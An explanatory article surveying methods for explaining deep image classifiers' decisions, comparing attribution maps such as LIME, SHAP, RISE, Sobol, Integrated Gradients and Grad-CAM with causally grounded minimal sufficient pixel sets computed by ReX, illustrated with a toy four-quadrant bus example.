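# Black-box and causally grounded explanations of deep image classifiers

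## What it means to explain an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "bus" or "starfish". The class with the highest score is the label. The input is a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel, and the same grid always gives the same scores. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the grid through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. The usual training collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Anyone with a trained network can look up every weight, but there are tens or hundreds of millions of them, and nobody can tell from them why the network labelled a particular photograph "bus". Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods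 to explain such decisions afterwards, but they disagree about what counts as an explanation.

Two network designs matter here. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image, so each feature in an early layer depends on a small window of pixels. Stacking layers widens the window but keeps its centre at the same spot (*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, 2024). The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, the unit that a language model uses for a word or part of a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 tokens. Self-attention mixes information among all the tokens, so any patch can affect the processing of any other from the first layer on. An extra token that represents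 no patch gathers the result, and a final layer turns it into class scores. The CNN design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, while a ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs after training on ImageNet alone, and matched or beat the best CNNs after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

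A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to explain its decisions. It is local if it concerns one image ("why did the model classify this photograph as a bus?") and global if it concerns a whole class. The most familiar local post-hoc explanation is the attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output and usually appears as a heat map over the image. Heat maps from different tools look alike but measure different quantities. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that, of two widely used tools, LIME shows the weights of a simple linear model fitted around the image, while RISE shows an average over random maskings. The two share no definition of explanation that would let us compare them.

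### What the explainer may see, and what the explanation claims

"Black-box" describes an explainer's access to the model, and "causal" describes the kind of statement the explanation makes. The common contrast between black-box and causal explanations confuses these two properties.

Black-box access means that the explainer can only choose inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the explainer can also read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Grey-box access lies between the two, but definitions of it differ. Gradients, for example, measure how a tiny change in each pixel would shift the score. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count them as white-box information in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, while Chockler and colleagues call a method grey-box if it needs only the output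 and gradients.

Often an explainer can only query the classifier and observe its outputs. A hospital, for example, may use a proprietary classifier whose vendor reveals only the top label. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with this kind of access has too many possible inputs to try, must rely on hunches about which ones are relevant, and cannot study the system's components separately. They compare this to judging software without being able to read or modify the source code. This is a good argument about how much an explainer can find out, but it does not bear on whether a fact established by queries is a causal fact.

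"If everything except this wheel turns grey, the label is still 'bus'" is a causal claim about a photograph, and one run of the model can show whether it is true. An importance score, such as "this wheel has an importance of 0.8", can't be checked with a single run because it summarises many runs, or a gradient, under some rule for dividing up the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every score of this kind depends on choices such as this rule and what to put in place of a missing feature, and that a heat map means little to a reader who doesn't know those choices.

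How much access a method has to the network is independent of the kind of claim it makes. ReX, a tool built by Chockler and colleagues, has only black-box access, yet it makes a causal claim by identifying a set of pixels that it has checked are sufficient for the label. Grad-CAM, a popular method for CNNs, uses the network's last convolutional layer and the gradients flowing into it, but it computes a score without changing the image or the network, so it tests no causal claim.

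Every masking method already performs experiments, which blurs the line further. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), for example, darkens random combinations of pixels, records the class score each time, and averages the results into a map. Darkening a pixel and observing the output is an intervention in the full sense of the word. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) notes that the pixels of a given image deterministically cause the output, and that intervening on pixels merely means changing them. RISE and ReX both experiment on pixels, but RISE reports an average, while ReX reports pixels it has checked are sufficient for the classification.

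### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model, as Halpern and Pearl define it, consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and structural equations, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) illustrates this with a forest fire. Three variables record whether each of three arsonists drops a match, and a fourth records whether the forest burns. Under the equation for the fourth variable, the forest burns on a dry day if at least one match is dropped; on a wetter day, it might take two. Factors outside the model, together called the context, determine who drops a match and how dry the forest is.

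Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and using the remaining equations to compute the effects. Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x). Observing that X equals x is different because the observation also provides information about whatever is usually associated with X.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very simple example. A program has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and returns X₁, ignoring X₂. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Someone who observes that X₂ is 1 can therefore infer that the output is 1. Someone who sets X₂ to 1 and lets X₁ vary as usual finds an average output of one half, the same as before, which correctly shows that X₂ has no effect. Janzing and colleagues show that a well-known method of computing attribution scores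 wrongly gives X₂ a nonzero score if its averages are based on observing inputs rather than setting them.

Goyal and colleagues describe the same problem with images. Suppose that cars and bicycles appear together in most of the training images, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. A method that looks for whatever correlates with the label "bicycle" will identify cars, even though editing them out of the images and rerunning the classifier barely changes its output.

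These are all claims about a program, not about traffic or forests, and the two are easy to confuse. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that changing an input and observing the change in prediction generally reveals only an association in the world, not a cause. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone raises the sales figure, even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning. Cheng, Xu and colleagues prove that causes of the prediction and causes of the real outcome coincide under strict conditions: no direct cause of the outcome is missing from the inputs, no input is an effect of the outcome, the statistical dependencies in the data mirror the true causal graph, and the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem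 by separating an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and making causal claims only about the numbers. Explaining a classifier's decision requires only causal claims of this kind, because the decision is the program's output.

Chockler and colleagues turn a classifier and an image into a causal model. Each pixel gets a variable, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a masking value such as grey replaces it. The output variable is 1 if the partly masked image still gets the original label and 0 otherwise. The entire network is the single equation for the output. Black-box access suffices because the equation only has to be run, not written down.

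The construction assumes that setting one pixel does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern adopt this assumption for convenience and concede that it is generally false, since if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below should show its eye. Two years later, Chockler and colleagues defend it as accurate, because painting over part of an image file changes no pixel outside that part. These positions are compatible because the concession concerns the scene in front of the camera, while the defence concerns the file, which is what masking operates on. The dependencies between pixels matter again when someone asks what the classifier would have returned had the cat not been there, because that question is about the scene.

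### A toy bus

In a simple invented example, an image has four quadrants, each either visible or hidden. The model returns "bus" if quadrant 3 is visible, or if quadrants 1 and 2 are both visible. Quadrant 4 has no effect. The example simplifies what happens with real photographs. Chockler and colleagues show a partly hidden bus whose rear tyre alone was enough for the label, but whose front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one.

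| Quadrant 1 | Quadrant 2 | Quadrant 3 | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | not bus |
| visible | hidden | hidden | not bus |
| hidden | visible | hidden | not bus |
| visible | visible | hidden | bus |
| hidden | hidden | visible | bus |
| visible | hidden | visible | bus |
| hidden | visible | visible | bus |
| visible | visible | visible | bus |

Each row holds whether quadrant 4 is visible or hidden, so the eight rows cover all sixteen possible maskings.

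A set of quadrants is sufficient for the label "bus" if the classifier outputs "bus" whenever the set is shown, whatever happens to the other quadrants. Quadrant 3 is sufficient by itself, and so are quadrants 1 and 2 together. Neither contains a smaller sufficient set. A label is overdetermined when several separate parts of the image are each sufficient for it, as they are here.

Necessity is harder to define. The everyday test is the but-for test, which counts a quadrant as a cause if the label would have been different without it. Hiding any single quadrant of the full image leaves the label unchanged, so no quadrant passes. The test therefore misses the difference between quadrant 3, which plainly contributes to the label, and quadrant 4, which does not. Halpern's definition of an actual cause allows a cause to have several parts, as long as none is superfluous. Hiding quadrants 1 and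 3 together removes the label, as does hiding 2 and 3 together, but hiding only one quadrant from either pair does not. Quadrants 1, 2 and 3 are therefore each part of a cause, while quadrant 4 is not.

Definitions of explanation differ in how much necessity they require. Chockler and Halpern discuss an election in which one vote is enough for victory and all three voters support the candidate. On their account, each vote separately explains the victory. A stricter definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, requires that some part of the explanation be an actual cause in every situation where the explanation holds, so it accepts only the three votes together. In the bus example, the stricter definition would reject "quadrant 3" and accept "quadrants 1 and 3", even though quadrant 1 adds nothing once quadrant 3 is visible. Chockler and Halpern find the stricter definition's conclusion about the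 election unreasonable, and the bus example gives little reason to disagree.

### Measuring whether an explanation is any good

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. It is the property most people want, but it is hard to measure. A researcher who already knew what the model relies on would not need the explanation, so in practice researchers use proxy measures.

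The best-known tests of attribution maps are the insertion and deletion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues. For deletion, the tester removes pixels in order of attributed importance, most important first, and plots the class score against the fraction removed. If the map has picked out the right pixels, the score should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. For insertion, the tester starts from an image with the content removed and adds pixels in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a large area is good.

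The insertion and deletion curves both depend on what replaces a removed pixel, so the same map can get a different score if the replacement changes. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that revealing an oval region on a plain canvas can produce the label "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

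Deletion can also give a sensible map a poor score when separate parts of the image are each enough for the label. In the toy bus example, quadrant 3 is the only quadrant that suffices alone, so a sensible map might well rank it first. But deleting it leaves the label as "bus", because quadrants 1 and 2 remain. Chockler and colleagues report a real example, an image of a starfish with four separate regions that are each enough for the label. Their map of it had an excellent insertion area of 0.97 and an apparently poor deletion area of 0.32 (both relative to the model's score on the whole image). They conclude that deletion scores reflect the image and the model more than the explanation. This conclusion favours their own method, ReX, which does not score best on deletion, but the reasoning holds for any overdetermined label.

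Localisation is how well an explanation overlaps the region that a person has marked as the object or, in a medical scan, the lesion. In one version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the marked box. Localisation is easy to compute once the boxes exist, but it does not measure faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but counts as a miss in the pointing game. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can overlap the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues' finding that popular faithfulness measures agree only weakly with each other, so the best method on one measure may be the worst on another.

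### Four positions

Researchers who defend attribution maps hold that a score for every pixel, which can be computed for almost any model with little computation, shows a user where the evidence for a label lies. Others want the explanation to be a minimal sufficient pixel set, meaning one that keeps the label when all other pixels are masked and contains no smaller set that does the same. A third group, including Goyal and colleagues, would change what the image depicts, for instance by adding or removing a bicycle, because people reason about objects and properties rather than pixels. A fourth group holds that an explanation has to reach the network's internal workings. Its characteristic tool is activation patching, which *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes as copying an activation from a clean run into a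 corrupted run and measuring how far this restores the clean answer.

Researchers disagree on three points. The first, and most technical, is what it means to hide part of an image. A grey rectangle is itself visible, and a network may react to it, a distortion known as missingness bias. The second is whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do or find out what is wrong with it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that also contributes new attribution methods, reports that such methods were enough to reveal biases in simple settings but were of little use to real users in complex ones. It suggests that one reason is that the maps show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there. The third concerns large vision models. Grad-CAM was designed around convolutional layers, which a standard ViT lacks, and methods that must run the model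 many times for each image need more computation as the model grows.

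## The case for attribution maps

The case for attribution maps is mainly practical. Computing one requires a trained classifier and a rule for dividing credit for its output among parts of the image, but no formal account of cause. Several of these rules only need to query the classifier, so they work with any classifier, and a map usually takes seconds or less to compute. In easy cases, the map also makes it clear that a model relies on the wrong thing.

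The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the LIME method. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's maps for the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

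This was an easy test because the classifier had a single flaw that anyone could name. There was also no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the images a second time. Still, the jump from 12 to 25 is large, and a map that highlights the snow around a husky needs little interpretation. Petsiuk and colleagues report an unplanned example. ResNet50, a common CNN, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. Both cases fit Fel's conclusion that attribution maps are good enough to reveal biases in simple settings.

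In the formulas below, a mask z has one entry zᵢ per region of the image, 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and f(z) is the class score of the masked image. For the toy bus, f(z) is 1 if the classifier labels the masked image "bus" and 0 otherwise.

### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper, describes moving a grey square across the image and recording the classifier's output at each position. The score of a region is the drop in output when the square covers it:

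$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(\text{whole image}) - f(\text{image with only region } i \text{ hidden})$$

This takes one query per region, and the result is easy to understand. It fails when the label is overdetermined, for the same reason the but-for test does. All four quadrants of the toy bus get 0, including quadrant 3. Fel, Cadène and colleagues make the same point about faces in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021): hiding one eye or the mouth may barely lower the score, while hiding both lowers it a lot.

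### Hiding many regions at once

LIME hides regions in random combinations and fits a simple model to the results. It first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered image, and looks for a linear function g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d that reproduces the classifier's scores. The fit minimises

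$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2, \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where D(z) is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ sets how quickly an altered image loses influence as that distance grows. LIME also caps the number of superpixels with a nonzero weight, so that a person can take in the result. The weights are the explanation.

LIME can work even when a vendor reveals only the top label, because Ribeiro and colleagues allow the classifier's output f to be a yes-or-no indicator for a class. To check LIME against known answers, they tested it on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction. It recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They acknowledge that LIME cannot explain every prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels explains the label, because the tone covers the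 whole image.

If every mask of the toy bus counts equally, each quadrant's weight is the average score when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. For quadrant 3 this is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, because a quarter of the masks that hide it leave both quadrants 1 and 2 visible. LIME, however, counts masks near the original image more heavily, to a degree set by σ, which most users never see. As σ shrinks, only masks that hide at most one quadrant still matter, and all the weights, including quadrant 3's, fall towards 0, as in occlusion.

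Shapley values avoid this setting. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a way to divide a joint profit among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to classifiers under the name SHAP. The regions are the players and the class score is the profit. Starting with everything hidden, reveal the regions in a random order and credit each with the change in score at the moment it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

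$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here d is the number of regions, S ranges over every set of regions that excludes i, and f(S) is the score when only S is visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In the toy bus, quadrant 1 changes the label only if quadrant 2 is already visible and quadrant 3 is not. Of the six possible orders of these three quadrants, only the order 2, 1, 3 meets that condition, so quadrant 1 gets 1/6.

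Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores sum to the difference between the output for the whole image and the output with everything hidden.
- Missingness: a feature that was absent from the start gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

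The equally weighted linear fit lacks local accuracy. Its weights for the toy bus sum to 5/4, although the score rises only from 0 to 1.

This theorem is the strongest formal argument that any attribution method has, but it assumes a definition of "hidden". Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected output given the visible features, then approximate it by treating the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that this definition is equivalent to replacing the hidden features only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

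Exact Shapley values are also out of reach for most images, because they require every possible masking: 16 for the toy bus, but more than a thousand trillion for 50 superpixels. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's black-box method, estimates them from a sample of masks. It uses a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

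where |z| is the number of visible regions. With four quadrants, a mask that shows one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a mask that shows two gets 1/8. The full and the empty mask get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both exactly. LIME gives a nearly empty image hardly any weight, whereas KernelSHAP gives it as much as a nearly complete one.

RISE does no fitting at all. The score of a pixel is the average class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible:

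$$\text{RISE}_i=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(z)\mid z_i=1\,]$$

To make each mask for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it with smooth edges to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount. They don't switch pixels on and off independently because tiny scattered changes can produce erratic scores and there are far too many combinations to sample. They used 4,000 masks per image for one CNN and 8,000 for ResNet50. On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.727 (higher is better). LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals, had 0.123 and 0.677. LIME used only 1,000 samples per image, so its comparison with RISE was not quite even.

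The Sobol method of Fel and colleagues measures how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for. It dims regions by random amounts, instead of only showing or hiding them, and computes two indices:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid z_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that region i explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction that involves i. It is the average share of the variance that remains when all the other regions, written z₍∼ᵢ₎, are held fixed. If each of the toy bus's quadrants is visible half the time, quadrant 1 has a first-order index of 1/15 and a total index of 4/15. Three quarters of its importance therefore comes from interactions with other quadrants, which no other method here reports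 separately.

To estimate the total index, the method draws two sets of N masks. For each region, it copies the first set, replaces that region's values with those from the second, and measures how much the classifier's outputs change. This takes N(d + 2) runs of the classifier for d regions, or 3,936 for an 11-by-11 grid with N = 32. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which spreads the samples more evenly than random draws and so needs fewer of them. After 1,000 runs, the Sobol map's ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.8 with its ranking after 10,000 runs. For RISE, the correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 runs and 0.73 after 7,000.

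Fel and colleagues compared deletion areas for four CNNs on 2,000 ImageNet images. Sobol beat RISE on all four. It narrowly beat Integrated Gradients, the best gradient-based method, on one network (0.121 against 0.123) and lost to it on the other three. Having only black-box access therefore worsens the score surprisingly little on this measure. However, occlusion did worse than removing pixels at random on every network, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had found it only slightly worse than Grad-CAM, so these scores must depend heavily on the details of the test.

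### Following the gradient

A gradient gives the class score's sensitivity to every pixel in one backward pass through the network, which takes far less compute than thousands of queries. But gradients often vanish when the class score is near its maximum, because tiny changes to even the most important pixels then have almost no effect on the score.

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by adding up gradients along the way from a blank baseline image x′ to the real image x:

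$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i over the fade, and multiplying it by the change in the pixel gives that pixel's contribution. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are needed for an error within 5%. The method needs gradients but no other internal information, so Chockler and colleagues class it as grey-box.

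As with SHAP, part of the appeal of Integrated Gradients is a list of axioms. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the original claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method to satisfy the desired axioms, but later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the result with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods.

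The toy bus has no gradient because its quadrants are either visible or hidden. To use Integrated Gradients, someone has to decide what the model returns for half-dimmed quadrants. The formula f = z₃ + z₁z₂ − z₁z₂z₃ labels all sixteen maskings correctly, and Integrated Gradients applied to it returns exactly the Shapley values. Replacing z₁ with z₁² leaves all sixteen labels the same but changes the scores of quadrants 2 and 3 from 1/6 and 2/3 to 1/12 and 3/4. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on how a network treats faded images that no user will ever give it.

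Grad-CAM looks for evidence inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a CNN produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) weights each feature map Aᵏ by its average gradient and adds them up:

$$a_k=\text{average over positions of }\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k}, \qquad \text{map}=\sum_k a_k A^k$$

The usual version then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives a variant that drops the negative weights before adding. Grad-CAM takes a single backward pass and produces a blurry patch over the places where patterns that favour the class occurred. In the original experiments, these maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The toy bus has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM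 gives it no score.

### Why one model gets several sets of scores

| Method | What the score measures | Access | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | drop in score when only this region disappears | queries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit, all masks equal | average change from revealing the region | queries | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Shapley values | average change when regions appear in random order | queries | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
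| RISE, half the quadrants visible on average | average score while the region is visible | queries | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Sobol, total index | share of the variation that involves the region | queries | 4/15 | 4/15 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, first formula | average gradient as the image fades in, times the change | gradients | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

Every row correctly describes the same model. For any quadrant, the sixteen maskings form eight pairs whose members differ only in whether that quadrant is visible. Revealing quadrant 3 changes the label in six of the eight pairs, all except the two in which quadrants 1 and 2 are both already visible.

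Occlusion uses only the pair in which all the other quadrants are visible. This is one of the two pairs in which the label doesn't change, so quadrant 3 gets 0. The linear fit weights all eight pairs equally, so quadrant 3 gets 6/8. Shapley values give a weight of 1/4 each to the pair with no other quadrant visible and the pair with all of them visible, and 1/12 to each of the remaining six. The weights of the pairs in which the label changes add up to 2/3, which is quadrant 3's score.

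RISE does not compare the classifier's output when a quadrant is visible with its output when that quadrant is hidden. Quadrant 4 has no effect on the label, but it scores 5/8 because five of the eight maskings that show it also show enough of the other quadrants to produce "bus". A reader who took these scores as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that quadrant 4 matters almost as much as quadrant 1. The scores still rank the quadrants correctly, and insertion and deletion curves use only the ranking. Subtracting the average output when the quadrant is hidden would give the same numbers as the linear fit.

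### Attribution methods in 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make the maps sharper or to get better insertion and deletion scores. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce the maps, and train it directly on those two scores. The difficulty is that both scores depend on sorting the pixels by importance, and sorting has no useful gradient. They replace the sort with a smooth approximation, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. Once trained, the second network produces a map in a single pass, and a few extra training steps on the image at hand can improve it. For a ViT on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over three masking values, the results for the predicted class were:

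| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 |
| TIS, which removes sets of patch tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 |
| Learned ranking | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| Learned ranking, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 |

The learned ranking has an advantage here because it was trained on approximations of the two scores in the table. Schinagl and colleagues report that other measures confirm the improvement, but they concede that insertion and deletion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation. Their method also loses much of the convenience of attribution maps, because each new classifier needs its own explainer, and training one requires suitable images and gradients from the classifier.

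*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) addresses the grid-like patterns that ViT gradients tend to produce, which follow the patches. A ViT layer computes mixing weights from the image and then applies them to the image. Its gradient therefore has two parts, one for the effect of the current weights and one for how the weights themselves would change. The second part can be large and unstable, so DAVE discards it. It then averages the first part over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which removes most of the grid pattern.

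On ImageNet, DAVE had the best localisation in seven of eight comparisons on standard ViTs. In one comparison, the highest point of the map fell in the right region 65.8% of the time, against 53.8% for the next best method. Good localisation is only weak evidence of faithfulness, but Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance, starting with the least important, and the class score stayed higher with DAVE's ranking than with any other they tried.

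*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves methods that search for the best order in which to reveal image regions. A greedy search cuts the image into 64 regions and repeatedly reveals the one that raises the class score most. It can miss regions that raise the score only together. If quadrant 3 of the toy bus were unavailable, revealing quadrant 1 or quadrant 2 alone would not raise the score, so the search would not favor either. The paper's method, TRACE, therefore samples sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest scores, and samples more sets like them. The greedy search then starts from the best set.

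With a large ViT, this raised the insertion area on one group of ImageNet images from 0.843 to 0.868, with slightly fewer runs of the model. Deletion got worse on both CNNs tested. For ResNet-101, it rose from 0.130 to 0.142, while insertion improved from 0.841 to 0.848. Overdetermined labels would explain the worse deletion scores, since TRACE looks only for sufficient regions.

### Different scores for different questions

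In a study by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, six attribution methods explained the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Critics see this as proof that the maps are unreliable. Sarpong and Commey reply that the methods measure different things, so it is usually a mistake to ask which of two maps is correct. They say methods differ in what they count as an absent feature, what they compare the image with, which path they take between the two, which altered images they count as nearby, and what quantity they pass back through the network. Choosing a method means making these choices, and Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that no method can have every desirable property at once.

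The toy bus example supports this reply, since all of its scores are correct. But the reply only explains disagreements that come from different definitions. When a RISE map made with 7,000 masks has a correlation of just 0.73 with one made with 10,000, the difference is sampling noise, because both maps measure the same thing.

Some questions about a decision also cannot be answered from these scores. Suppose a second model returns "bus" only if quadrant 3 is visible together with quadrant 1 or quadrant 2. Its Shapley values are again 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0, and its equally weighted linear fit and Sobol indices also match those of the first model. Yet quadrant 3 alone is enough for the label only in the first model. Occlusion does distinguish the two models, since hiding quadrant 3 removes the label only in the second, so a defender of attribution maps can fairly recommend using more than one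 score. But hiding everything except quadrant 3 and running the model once tests directly whether that quadrant is enough.

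## The case for minimal sufficient pixel sets

Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern, David Kelly, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun base their definition of an explanation on whether a set of pixels is enough for the classifier to give the label. That question has a yes-or-no answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a heat map looks right. The definition comes from Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, and the ReX tool searches for pixel sets that meet it.

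### The definition

The causal model behind ReX has just two levels, the pixels and the label. Chockler and colleagues start from the fully masked image and call a set of pixels an explanation if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: revealing the pixels in the set, with all others still masked, restores the original label.
- Minimality: no strict subset of the set also restores it.

The toy bus has two explanations, {3} and {1, 2}. The set {1, 3} also restores the label, but it isn't minimal, because quadrant 3 does so alone. The set {1, 2} is minimal even though it is larger than {3}, because neither quadrant 1 nor quadrant 2 is enough without the other.

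These sets are actual causes only indirectly. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not getting the label. The theorem therefore concerns the blank image. In the photograph, where everything is visible, the actual causes of the label "bus" are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the pairs whose removal makes the classifier drop that label. The theorem also assumes that the blank image gets some other label. If it already gets the label being explained, the only explanation is the empty set.

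Halpern's general definition of explanation has a third requirement, that some part of the explanation belong to an actual cause in the given situation. Chockler and Halpern prove that this follows from the other requirements if the pixels do not affect one another and at least one way of altering them changes the label. The definition for images can therefore omit the third requirement.

A pixel's sufficient responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or zero if no explanation does. The four quadrants of the toy bus have responsibilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0. Unlike Shapley values, responsibilities distinguish this model from the one that needs quadrant 3 together with quadrant 1 or quadrant 2. The second model's responsibilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which shows that quadrant 3 is not enough by itself in that model.

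### Why ReX has to approximate

Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the model. Checking that it is minimal could take a run for every subset, and a set of just 140 pixels has about 10⁴² subsets. Real classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that revealing more of an image can lose a label that a smaller part produced. If they were monotonic, masking each of the 140 pixels in turn would be enough to check minimality.

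Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. To prove that a set is not an explanation, it is enough to run the model once and get the wrong label, or to produce one smaller subset that gets the right label.

Checking whether a set of pixels is an explanation is as hard as any problem in co-NP. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into an artificial classifier with n pixels, where a visible pixel stands for "true". This classifier returns the label if the formula is true or all n pixels are visible, but not if both hold. If nothing can make the formula true, only the complete image gets the label, so the set of all n pixels is an explanation. Otherwise, either a smaller set also gets the label or the complete image does not get it, so the full set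 is not an explanation. A fast test for explanations would therefore give a fast test for formulas that can never be true, and computer scientists generally expect that no such test exists.

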